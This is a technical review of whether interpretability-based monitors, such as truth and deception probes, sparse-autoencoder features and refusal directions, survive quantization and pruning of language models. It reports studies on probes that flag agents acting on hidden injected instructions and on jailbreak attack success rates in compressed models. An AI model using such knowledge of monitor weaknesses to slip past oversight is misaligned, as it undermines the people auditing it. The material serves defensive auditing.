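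In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) loaded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in NF4, then trained and tested probes on them to separate true answers from false ones. The study did not train or test the probes on a 16-bit model. The best linear probe for each model and dataset reached an AUC between 0.904 and 1.000.

Those figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because each test set had about 80 answers and Aiersilan reports the layer with the highest AUC. The answers came from the benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to false statements the models write themselves. Without a 16-bit comparison, the study cannot show whether quantization made the probes worse.

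### False alarms can rise without quantization

Alarm thresholds can also fail when users start sending different kinds of request, so an increase in alarms after a provider switches to a 4-bit build may not be due to the switch.

Gao gives an example in which the model stayed the same. A probe read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after the agent received a tool result containing hidden malicious instructions, and predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the probe flagged any attempt in which the agent did not carry out the instructions.

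Gao used 100 benign cases to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% with 95% confidence. On 75 new cases involving different user tasks, the probe raised 14 false alarms (18.67%). If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, a result at least this bad would occur about once in 570 trials. At that threshold, the probe caught 20 of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

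Hollinsworth and colleagues found much larger failures when they changed the data. When the training and test data came from the same source and the threshold was set to catch 90% of lies, every detector on a model with more than 1 billion parameters had a false-positive rate below 3%. Detectors trained on a different dataset had false-positive rates above 30% on Qwen models. In another test, they trained detectors on text from other models and applied them to replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At the settings that caught the most lies, the detectors flagged more than half of the truthful replies.

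The auditor can separate the two causes by running the same recent benign requests through the reference model and the build. If the alarm rate rose from 1% to 3% and the reference model also gives 3% on the recent requests, the traffic has changed. If the reference model still gives 1%, the cause is the build or the software around it.

### Rechecking the probe and resetting its threshold

The first comparison should use the same text, chat template, layer and token position in both versions. As in the behavioural tests, the auditor should include a null build and, if the quantized model runs in different software, also score the 16-bit model in that software.

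Varshney recommends plotting the build's scores against the reference model's and fitting a line to get the slope, the intercept and the scatter. Varshney knew of no earlier study of interpretability under compression that had done this. A slope near 1 with a nonzero intercept indicates a shift. In Varshney's constructed data, weakening the signal to 0.6 of its strength gave a slope of 0.69 and some scatter.

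The line can reveal a shift with far fewer prompts than counting alarms requires. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, then the average over 100 benign prompts has a standard error of 0.05, so a shift of 0.3 is easy to detect. The same 100 prompts would produce about one false alarm before the shift and two after it, too few to show a difference. But the highest benign scores, which cause the false alarms, may not shift by the average amount, so the auditor still needs a larger sample to set the threshold.

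The auditor should then compare each version's AUC and the share of harmful cases it catches when its own threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate. AUC alone isn't enough. In Gao, a probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

| Result on identical text | What to do |
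|---|---|
| Same separation, same scores | Keep the probe and the threshold |
| Same separation, shifted or rescaled scores | Keep the probe and reset the threshold |
| Worse separation | Repair or refit the probe, then set a new threshold |

To reset the threshold, the auditor needs benign cases that resemble current traffic and played no part in training the probe. Gao gives the smallest number $m$ of independent benign cases that can support a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ with 95% confidence:

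$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The minimum is 29 benign cases for a 10% limit, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. With only that many, the threshold has to be the highest benign score, which may be so high that the probe catches very little. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. With 1,000 cases and a 1% limit, Gao's rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The tenth-highest would match 1% of the sample but leave no allowance for chance. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates a web browser, had only 23 benign cases, so the rule gave no threshold.

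The cases have to be independent, so 299 steps from one long conversation count as one case. If the operator cares about how many tasks are interrupted, the auditor should take the highest score from each benign task and set the threshold using those scores. Using unlabelled traffic is risky because it may contain real attacks. If 0.5% of requests were attacks and the probe scored them highest, they would fill half of the top 1%, and a threshold set to flag that 1% would be too high.

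If separation has become worse, realigning the updated model's activations with the original's may take less work than refitting the probe, because it requires no new labels. In Duan's test, realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed repair. Refitting requires labelled examples and produces a new probe, so the original probe's accuracy on the reference model is not evidence that the new one works.

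A probe that runs on replies needs a second comparison, in which the original and quantized models each generate their own text. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies often word their replies differently, and a comparison on identical text leaves out any effect this has on the scores. If the probe predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, the auditor also has to label what the quantized model does. With the original model's labels, a correct prediction would count as an error whenever quantization had changed the outcome.

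An operator can also leave the probe on the reference model and run the build's text through that model. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for fine-tuned models, whose replies they scored using the original model's activations. For a quantized build, this requires an extra full-precision pass over every conversation, which cancels much of the saving from quantization. The probe still reads activations from the model it was trained on, although a change in traffic can still make the alarm threshold wrong. Because the score is based on how the reference model processes the text, it could miss anything that appears only in the build's own activations.

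## Testing whether sparse-autoencoder features survive quantization

A sparse autoencoder extracts thousands of features from a model's activations, whereas a probe detects one property. If an auditor finds a feature that activates when the reference model writes something deceptive, the finding applies to a quantized build only if the same feature also activates when that build writes something deceptive. Duan's study of sparse-autoencoder features tests this most directly.

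### Reading both versions with one frozen SAE

In the notation of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, an SAE converts an activation vector $x$ into features $f(x)$, then uses the features to reconstruct the vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature starts as a weighted sum of activations plus an offset, like a linear probe's score. The function $\sigma$ then sets most features to zero.

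Duan took public SAEs trained on the full-precision models and left them unchanged, so in the terms used here the SAE is transferred. Duan ran the same Wikipedia text through the original and the rounded copy, recorded the activations at one layer, and passed both sets through the SAE. Each feature $j$ then has two readings for every token $t$: $u_t$ from the original and $v_t$ from the copy. The feature's score is the correlation between them:

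$$c_j = \frac{\sum_t (u_t-\bar{u})(v_t-\bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t-\bar{u})^2 \, \sum_t (v_t-\bar{v})^2}}$$

Duan calls a feature survived if its score is above 0.9, damaged if it is below 0.5, and degraded if it is in between.

These cutoffs are conventions, but simple arithmetic gives them a meaning. If quantization adds noise that is independent of the original reading, the correlation depends only on the ratio of the noise variance $\sigma_e^2$ to the signal variance $\sigma_u^2$:

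$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_e^2/\sigma_u^2}}$$

The last column restates each correlation cutoff as the share of a feature's firings (tokens on which it is active) that would have to move to other tokens to produce that correlation. These shares are for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens in both versions, always at the same strength.

| Correlation | Noise variance as a share of signal variance | Firings that move to other tokens |
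|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 104% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 300% | 50% |

The degraded band is therefore very wide. A feature at 0.89 is nearly intact, while one at 0.51 has almost three times as much noise as signal.

Correlation also ignores changes of scale, so, as with probes, an auditor should record the slope between the two sets of readings too.

### What survived at each precision

Duan tested Pythia-70M at layer 4 and Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times larger, at layer 12. Duan quantized both models with round-to-nearest (RTN), using one scale for each output channel.

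| Bits | Pythia survived | Pythia damaged | Pythia perplexity | Gemma survived | Gemma damaged | Gemma perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

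In the 8-bit copies, which served as null builds, 1% to 2% of features fell below the cutoff even with very little rounding. Losses grew steadily as precision dropped below 8 bits. Most features degraded before they became damaged. At 6 bits, for example, almost half of Gemma's features were degraded and none were damaged.

The survival rates depend heavily on the correlation cutoff. Gemma's median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, so just over half of its features survived, and a slightly stricter cutoff would have left fewer than half. On Pythia at 6 bits, 80.1% of features survived with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44.4% with a cutoff of 0.95. Survival rates are therefore more useful when reported with the median correlation.

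In the 7-bit Gemma copy, perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the features degraded. Duan reproduced the improvement on five text samples and with a second perplexity calculation that gives the model more context. By that second method, the 6-bit copy's perplexity was also better than the original's, by 3.5%, although only 51.3% of its features survived.

Gemma's baseline makes this result harder to interpret. The original model's perplexity was 458.5 by the first method and 46.4 by the second, while the much smaller Pythia scored 67.8 by the first. The models split text into tokens differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Gemma seems to have predicted the text unusually badly. If something in the setup was impairing the model, a small drop in perplexity after rounding is weak evidence about its quality, and the activations may not be typical either. Repeating the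 test in a setup where the original predicts text normally would settle this. The broader point holds without Gemma, because 13.7% of features degraded in the 7-bit Pythia copy while perplexity rose only 2.3%.

### Which features are fragile

Duan could predict which features would survive at 6 bits from four statistics of the full-precision model: how often a feature fires, its mean activation, its peak activation, and the ratio of peak to mean. The predictor's AUC was 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma. Peak activation was the best single predictor. In the quarter of features with the lowest peaks, 13% survived on Pythia and 5% on Gemma, compared with 96% and 92% in the quarter with the highest peaks. Rounding noise probably obscures weak signals first.

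This helps an auditor who has only the reference model, since a low peak is a clear reason to distrust a feature. But Duan fitted and tested each predictor on features from the same model and build. The ranking may well carry over to another build, but the survival probabilities probably won't.

Duan also compared the 6-bit copies to magnitude-pruned copies with about the same perplexity, made by removing 17.5% of the weights from Pythia and 16.25% from Gemma. Of the features that failed to survive under at least one method, 86% failed under both on Pythia and 79% on Gemma. If the two methods had affected unrelated features, these figures would have been about 24% and 37%.

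The Gemma result is stronger than it looks because the overlap could not have exceeded 0.79, given that pruning left 61.4% of features below the cutoff and rounding left 48.7%. Almost every feature that fell below the cutoff under rounding also did so under pruning.

This suggests that survival depends mostly on a feature's strength relative to the overall disturbance, and much less on the pattern of the errors. Kaya found nearly the opposite for refusal, where shuffling the rounding errors removed most of the shift. A survival rate may therefore be a reasonable guide to how features will fare in a similarly disturbed build, but a poor guide to whether that build will refuse less often.

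### From simulated rounding to the builds that users get

Duan's 4-bit rounding is cruder than most 4-bit formats in use, such as GPTQ, AWQ and grouped formats. GPTQ preserves layer outputs, and an SAE takes the sum of those outputs as input, so more than the 12.4% of features that survived Duan's 4-bit rounding would probably survive in a good 4-bit build. However, Duan rounded only the weights, so the simulation is milder in that respect than some deployed builds, which also round activations.

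*How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) gives some indirect evidence that the details of the format matter. This single-author preprint compresses the stored activations used to train SAEs, not the model itself. When Yeung stored GPT-2's activations at 4 bits but kept 16 outlier dimensions at 16 bits, 99.9% of features still correlated above 0.9. This method rounds each activation only once, whereas errors from rounded weights pass through many layers, so the result doesn't predict how well features would survive in a 4-bit model. It does show that bit width alone doesn't determine survival. The question still needs a simple experiment that runs Duan's test on GPTQ, AWQ and NF4 copies of Gemma-2-2B with the same SAE and text.

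The choice of layer matters at least as much. Duan's main results use one layer per model, with a check at layer 2 of Pythia.

| Bits | Survived at layer 2 | Survived at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 99.95% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 38.0% |

Duan presents this check as a sign that the result is not specific to one layer. Survival falls with precision at both layers, but an auditor who read only layer 2 would have called the 6-bit copy practically intact. Errors probably build up from layer to layer, but the two layers also have different SAEs, and one may be more sensitive than the other. To separate these causes, a researcher could add noise of the same relative size to the full-precision activations at both layers and compare how many features survive. Google has released SAEs across the layers of Gemma 2, so the full sweep is possible there too.

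The most important gap is whether features still influence the model's output in the same way after quantization. A feature whose readings have become noisy may still have the same influence, for example if the noise affects only weak firings that don't affect later layers. A feature with a high correlation may also have lost its influence if rounding changed the layers that use it. Duan names causal tests as the next step. One such test would remove a feature's contribution from the activations of both versions and compare how their predictions change. If removing a degraded feature has the same effect in both, the feature still plays the same role despite its degraded readings.

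Yeung ran a related test on GPT-2 by training a new SAE on compressed activations and looking for each old feature in it. About 38% of features had a match with closely correlated activations. For 38.7% of features, removing the feature changed the model's predictions in the same way as removing its match. The similar percentages suggest that correlation is a reasonable stand-in for function, but the model's weights never changed, so how later layers use the features could not have changed either.

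### Why reconstruction error can miss changed features

Another way to check an SAE on a quantized model is to measure how well it reconstructs that model's activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, reports FVU for two more recent models, each read at one layer with its own pretrained SAE. The 8-bit copies were made with LLM.int8() and the 4-bit copies with NF4.

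| Model | FVU, 16-bit | FVU, 8-bit | FVU, 4-bit | Rise in prediction loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 | 2.7% |

The author concludes that developers may be able to reuse one SAE across precisions instead of training a new one for each. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* that reconstruction also holds up fairly well after pruning. The LessWrong author adds that good reconstruction is necessary for finding features but does not prove that the features are the same.

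The analysis contains evidence that the features changed. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's reconstruction with the quantized model's activations, not the original model's, so it can stay the same when features change. Suppose an SAE has two features, each of which reads one dimension. The original model's activation is (3, 1) and the quantized model's is (2, 2). The SAE reconstructs both perfectly, so FVU is zero both times, but one feature has fallen by a third and the other has doubled.

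In the measured data, quantization moved the activations by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's reconstruction error. If the features had stayed the same, the reconstruction would have too, and the movement would have counted as extra error, roughly doubling FVU or more. FVU rose by less than 10%, so the features must have changed enough for the reconstruction to follow the activations. This doesn't show whether a few features changed a lot or many changed slightly.

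In Yeung's data, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose only from 0.1355 to 0.1361 across SAEs trained on increasingly compressed activations, while the share of original features with a match fell from 60.6% to 37.6%.

The very low FVU of the Gemma 3 SAEs, about a fortieth of Yeung's, may also make the measure less sensitive. It may be this low because a few outlier dimensions account for most of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs them well gets a low FVU even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Recomputing FVU without those dimensions would test this. The SAE computes every feature's activation before reconstructing its input, so saving those activations would allow Duan's correlation test with almost no extra computation.

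### Training a new SAE on the quantized model

An auditor might instead train a new SAE on the quantized model and count how many of the old features reappear. This count is nearly meaningless without controls, because SAE training is unstable. When Yeung trained two SAEs on identical GPT-2 activations with different random seeds, only 23.0% of features matched. With the same seed and the same data, all of them matched, but changing one in a million stored values by the smallest possible amount reduced the match to 70.5%.

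If 40% of features match between an SAE trained on the original model and one trained on a 4-bit copy, quantization may not explain the other 60%, because two SAEs trained on the original with different seeds might match even less. An auditor needs to measure that baseline on the same model and layer, because it varies. In Yeung's tests, it ranged from 15.7% to 23.0% between models and layers, and rose to 42.3% with ten times as much training.

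Freezing the SAE avoids this instability, so Duan's design is better suited to comparing builds. However, Yeung found that the distance between the original and compressed activations ranked compression methods almost exactly as the frozen SAE's correlations did. If the same holds for quantized weights, an overall survival rate adds little to a measurement of how far the activations moved, and the SAE is informative mainly because it shows which features changed.

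### Counting neurons and danger words

Singh and Sajjad (2025) studied individual neurons instead of SAE features. Only Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B had many dead neurons, whose activations stay at or near zero on every input. In OPT-6.7B's first layer, 23.4% of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 23.5% at 8 and 23.4% at 4.

Singh and Sajjad's other measures changed more. They called a neuron salient if its contribution to an answer was more than 80% of the top neuron's in that layer. In Mistral-7B's first layer, the number of salient neurons fell from 513 at 16 bits to 444 at 8 bits and 142 at 4 bits. Smaller models tended to gain salient neurons. Singh and Sajjad consider none of these changes drastic, but a 72% drop in one layer deserves an explanation. It could be an artefact of the definition, since a rise in the top neuron's contribution would disqualify other neurons whose contributions had not changed.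 Checking whether the 142 neurons were among the original 513 would show how much had really changed.

The number of redundant neurons did not fall steadily with precision either. Phi-2 had about 907,000 pairs of strongly correlated neurons at 16 bits, 749,000 at 8 and 782,000 at 4, so the 8-bit copy changed more than the 4-bit one. SAE survival, by contrast, fell with every bit removed.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a third kind of reading, the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer, and converts the activations into a ranking of words the model might go on to use. At the end of each prompt, the paper counts how many of the top 100 words in every layer come from a fixed list of safety words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". It compares 313 harmful prompts with 320 harmless ones that have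 alarming wording. The AUC is the chance that a harmful prompt gets a higher count than a harmless one.

At 8 bits, the AUC changed by at most 0.011 in any of the six models. The table compares 16-bit weights with NF4.

| Model | AUC, 16-bit | AUC, NF4 | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
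| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Only Qwen3-1.7B clearly lost some of its ability to separate the prompts, but it gave no more harmful replies than before quantization. The AUC rose in the model whose refusal direction had been removed. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding erased part of that edit, much as it can undo unlearning. Even so, that model gave harmful replies to only about nine fewer of the 313 prompts, and it still never refused outright.

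The paper also counts words associated with compliance, such as "sure" and "step". In the three ordinary Qwen models, NF4 shifted these words towards harmful prompts, and the paper describes rising compliance as the main vulnerability of quantized models. Its behavioural results don't support this, because harmful replies didn't increase in any of the six NF4 copies. Polite refusals contain many of the same words, as the paper acknowledges, so the shift may reflect a change of phrasing.

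### Why the results diverge at 4 bits

At 8 bits, these studies mostly agree that little changes inside the model. At 4 bits, Duan finds that about seven in eight features do not survive, while reconstruction error and danger recognition hardly change. Part of this difference must come from the quantization format, since Duan used plain RTN and the others used NF4. The Jacobian lens is also refitted at each precision, so its stable AUC shows that the information is still readable, whereas Duan's SAE is transferred without refitting.

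Averaging probably matters too. Duan scores each feature separately, while the danger count adds up many words over all layers. Suppose 30 features carry the same signal and each has a correlation of 0.5 with its original, so its noise variance is three times its signal variance. If the errors are independent, averaging the features divides the noise variance by 30, to a tenth of the signal variance, and the average has a correlation of 0.95. A readout that combined the features would work almost as before, even though each feature would be on the edge of "damaged". This may also help explain why probes, which combine many dimensions, kept nearly all of their AUC in Duan's separate study.

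The danger count changed even where its AUC was stable. In the NF4 copy of Qwen3-4B, the average number of safety words on harmful prompts fell from 442 to 364, so an alarm set at a fixed count would have gone off less often.

A researcher could separate these explanations by measuring feature survival, reconstruction error and danger recognition on a single NF4 build of Gemma-2-2B, using both the original sparse autoencoder and a refitted one. High survival would suggest that Duan's rounding method is the main cause of the gap. Low survival with a stable AUC would mean that the combined measures miss real changes in individual features.

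For an audit that relies on a few named features, the overall survival rate matters less than those features' own scores. Duan's percentages cover only features active on more than 0.1% of Wikipedia tokens (44% of the Gemma SAE's features and 17% of the Pythia SAE's), so they may not include the features the audit relies on. A feature for deception, for example, could easily be too rare. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only about 50 times in Duan's 500,000 Gemma tokens, so the auditor should use text with many examples of what the feature is supposed to detect, along with similar text that has none.

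## Checking pruned models

Pruning deletes some of a model's connections, whereas rounding keeps them all and slightly changes their strength. A weight rounded from 0.12 to 0.1 still passes on most of its signal, but a weight pruned to 0 passes on none. If the developer prunes larger parts of the model, a component that the audit described may no longer exist.

*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of pruning. Unstructured pruning zeroes individual weights regardless of their position. Semi-structured pruning zeroes weights in fixed patterns that suit some hardware, such as two in every four (written 2:4). Structured pruning removes larger units, such as rows or columns of a weight matrix, and can extend to whole layers or to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

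| What the developer removed | What keeps its shape | Which tools still attach |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, scattered or in a 2:4 pattern | Every layer, head and activation vector | All of them |
| Attention heads or MLP neurons | The residual stream and the number of layers | Tools that read the residual stream; a finding about a removed head has no object, and the other heads may have new numbers |
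| Whole layers | The residual stream | All tools for the remaining layers, once the auditor has matched old layer numbers to new ones |
| Dimensions of the residual stream | The number of layers | None, until the auditor drops the matching entries from each probe, vector and SAE |

Layer removal is the easiest kind of pruning to mishandle, because the software gives no error. Suppose an audit placed a probe at layer 25 of a 32-layer model, and the developer then removed layers 21 to 24. The old layer 25 is now layer 21, and code that still reads layer 25 gets the output of the old layer 29. The vectors have the right length, so the probe still returns plausible but meaningless scores.

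If a model still shows a behaviour after pruning removes a head that was thought to produce it, other components must be producing it, and the auditor needs a new explanation.

The evidence on refusal directions, probes and SAE features comes from unstructured pruning, usually with half the weights removed. Providers who want speed have little reason to use this kind of pruning, so *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2:4 pattern instead.

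### How pruned models behave

Hong and colleagues compressed three models with 13 billion parameters (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna) to about half their size. They scored each copy on general knowledge and on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. With 8-bit quantization, every drop was smaller than 3 points out of 100. Pruning lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three aspects, and the affected aspects differed between models.

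They also quantized Llama 2 13B Chat. At 4 bits, it lost no more than 5 points on any aspect, and its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ. At 3 bits with GPTQ, it lost about 50 points on toxicity but only about 8 on general knowledge.

Later comparisons also rank quantization above pruning. In *LLMCBench* (2024), quantized models scored above 95 on trustworthiness and pruned models scored below 95. *UniComp* (2026) tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 4-bit quantization with AWQ scored higher on nearly every measure than pruning with Wanda, which removed 50% of the weights. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) tests both approaches, then continues with quantization alone.

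Hong and colleagues' other conclusion, that a 4-bit model keeps the trustworthiness of its original, has held up less well. Kadadekar's 4-bit builds dropped by up to 68 points on refusal, and Kaya's shifted in either direction depending on the model and method. Those models were smaller, but in Hong and colleagues' own tests, changing the random sample of calibration text moved some 4-bit GPTQ scores by more than 5 points, as much as the loss they were willing to accept.

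Heavily pruned models can also look safer than they are. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports that the share of truthful answers from magnitude-pruned copies of a model rose from 35.7% at 50% sparsity to 61.1% at 60%. But the share of informative answers fell from 90.3% to 41.5%, so the model was mostly avoiding falsehoods by saying very little. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 28.2% to 16.0%.

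### Where the refusal direction goes

Chhabra and Khalili looked for an internal reason why pruning does more harm than quantization. They compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct by half, using LLM.int8(), AWQ at 8 bits, and Wanda. They also applied magnitude pruning to both, but dropped the resulting Llama-3 model because its performance collapsed.

Chhabra and Khalili ran Wanda twice on each model, with different sample texts. One sample consisted of harmful requests with Llama-2's refusals, and the other of ordinary instructions, none of them related to safety.

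They searched for the refusal direction again in each version. They reported using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, contrary to Varshney's remark that they gave no number. The search computes a candidate direction at every layer and at each token position after the user's request. It selects the candidate whose removal most reduces refusals, considering only those that cause refusals when added and barely change the output on harmless prompts when removed.

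Chhabra and Khalili then repeated Arditi and colleagues' two tests and found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. Erasing the direction let more harmful requests succeed, so refusal depends on it. Adding it made the models refuse more harmless requests, so it is enough to cause refusal.

In the four quantized copies, the search selected the same layer and token as in the original, and the direction it found had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original direction. The pruned copies differed more. In the table, token −1 is the last token of the prompt, and the last four columns give the share of 100 harmful requests that succeeded under each kind of attack. The sampling attacks draw five replies per request.

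| Version | Layer, token | Cosine | Plain request | Adversarial suffix | Sampling, no chat template | Sampling, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 14, −1 | | 16% | 9% | 27% | 0.6% |
| Wanda, refusal sample | 12, −5 | 0.351 | 17% | 13% | 26% | 0% |
| Wanda, ordinary sample | 14, −5 | 0.539 | 17% | 24% | 31.6% | 2.2% |
| Magnitude | 12, −5 | 0.337 | 60% | 35% | 49.6% | 1% |
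| Llama-3, original | 12, −5 | | 1% | 1% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Wanda, refusal sample | 13, −5 | 0.732 | 1% | 4% | 7.6% | 7% |
| Wanda, ordinary sample | 12, −5 | 0.902 | 4% | 13% | 12% | 11.2% |

Five pruned copies of two models are too few to establish Chhabra and Khalili's conclusion that the change in direction explains why pruned models are less safe, and the Wanda copies show the opposite pattern. In both models, the Wanda copy whose direction moved less was the less safe one. The Llama-2 copy with a cosine of 0.351 behaved almost like the original. In the Llama-3 copy with a cosine of 0.902, the direction stayed at the same layer and token, yet every attack worked better than on the other Wanda copy.

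The sample text used for pruning is a simpler explanation. Wanda keeps weights whose inputs are large on that text, so a sample full of refusals probably preserves the weights that refusal depends on.

Magnitude pruning fits the claim better, with the lowest cosine similarity and by far the highest success rates for three of the four attacks. In the fourth, sampling with the chat template, only 1% of requests succeeded. But Chhabra and Khalili counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the 60% may be incoherent text from a damaged model.

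The comparison with quantization also includes attack rates, its most important figures, only for pruned copies. Kadadekar's builds show that a model can be unsafe even when the direction has barely moved.

The low cosines are also hard to interpret. Most of them compare directions from different layers or tokens, which may differ within the original model too. Computing the original model's direction at layer 12, token −5, would show how much of the drop to 0.351 comes from the change in layer or token. The search also reports only the best direction, so if two candidates scored almost equally, a slight disturbance to the model could change which one is selected without much change in how the model refuses.

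A better test would be to prune one model many times, varying only the random choice of sample texts, and check whether the copies whose direction moved further also refuse less.

### Strengthening the old direction

Chhabra and Khalili also propose a repair, which they call AIRD. It edits the matrices through which one layer of the pruned model writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

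Here $r$ is the original model's refusal direction and $\alpha$ is 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention. The edit multiplies the component of the layer's output along $r$ by $1+\alpha\|r\|^2$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

Most attack success rates fell, by up to 41% in relative terms. For plain requests to one Llama-2 copy, a 41% cut meant 10 successes in 100 instead of 17. The magnitude-pruned copy's rate fell by a fifth, but it still answered nearly half of the plain requests. Accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 2 points. At least one of the Llama-3 figures must be wrong, since a rate of 1% measured on 100 prompts cannot fall by 18.4%.

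The repair is weak evidence that the shift in the refusal direction caused the damage, because strengthening that direction would probably make the unpruned model refuse more too. Applying the same edit to the unpruned model would test this. The general benchmarks also don't show whether the repaired models refuse more harmless requests.

The original direction still seems to affect refusal in a pruned copy, even where a new search selects a very different one. An auditor should therefore test the original direction at its original location as well as running a new search.

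### Probes that get worse even when refitted

Fu and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained them again on a copy with half its weights pruned by Wanda. The statements covered six topics, such as cities and inventors. Each probe learned from five topics and then classified statements from the sixth. The table gives average accuracy at layer 12.

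| Type of probe | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| Difference in means | 90.2% | 74.9% |
| Truth and polarity directions (models negation separately) | 93.2% | 85.6% |
| Contrast-consistent search (uses no labels) | 82.2% | 55.2% |

Fu and colleagues refitted every probe, so outdated probes cannot explain these losses. In a separate measurement, the gap between true and false statements, relative to the spread within each group, shrank as sparsity rose. The pruned model therefore seems to separate true statements from false ones less clearly. Duan's transferred probes lost almost nothing under 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, but they were tested on other tasks and with a different measure.

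The best layers for probing stayed between about 10 and 15 at every sparsity level. An auditor can reasonably keep probing the same layer but needs to measure accuracy again on the pruned model. Fu and colleagues did not test probes trained on the original model on the pruned copy, so it is unknown how much worse a transferred probe would do.

How the pruning is spread over the layers also matters. Fu and colleagues' own method still removes half the weights overall but takes fewer from the middle layers, where true and false statements are easiest to separate. With the same sample text, it raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 77.8% to 80.8%. The record for a pruned build should therefore list the sparsity of each layer as well as the total.

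### What a good reconstruction can hide

The evidence on SAEs looks more reassuring at first. Gupte and colleagues took SAEs trained on the original GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B and applied them to copies with half their weights pruned using Wanda. They compared these SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned copies.

In Gemma's residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. Replacing the activations with the original SAE's reconstruction raised the pruned model's prediction loss from 3.125 to 3.234, while using the new SAE's reconstruction raised it to 3.297. Gupte and colleagues conclude that developers may not need to retrain SAEs for each compressed version.

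However, the new SAEs were a poor standard of comparison. The one for the residual stream used about 4,660 features per token, compared with 82 for the original SAE, so it was hardly sparse. This may explain its low scores on tests of whether features represent separate concepts. A properly sparse SAE trained on the pruned model might do considerably better. The study also omits the original SAE's results on the unpruned model, so it cannot show how much pruning worsened that SAE's performance.

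Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó include that baseline in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026). They applied Google's published SAEs to pruned copies of two Gemma models and measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

| Version | FVU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, original | 0.011 | 64 |
| Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 822 |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | over 1,000,000 |
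| Gemma 2 2B, original | 0.267 | 410 |
| Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 489 |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 904 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues judge the published SAEs usable on Wanda-pruned models up to 50% sparsity, which is fair if reconstruction is the only criterion. But reconstruction cannot be used to validate individual features, because it barely changed when the whole model failed. At 50% sparsity, Gemma 3 could no longer predict text, yet the SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance in its activations.

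Losing a single feature changes the average FVU too little to notice. If 82 features are active on a token and contribute equally at right angles to each other, each accounts for about 1.2% of the vector's squared length. If the SAE stopped detecting one that fires on one token in 1,000, the average FVU would rise by only about 0.00001. If the pruned model itself stopped representing the concept, FVU might not rise at all, because it compares the reconstruction with the pruned model's own activations.

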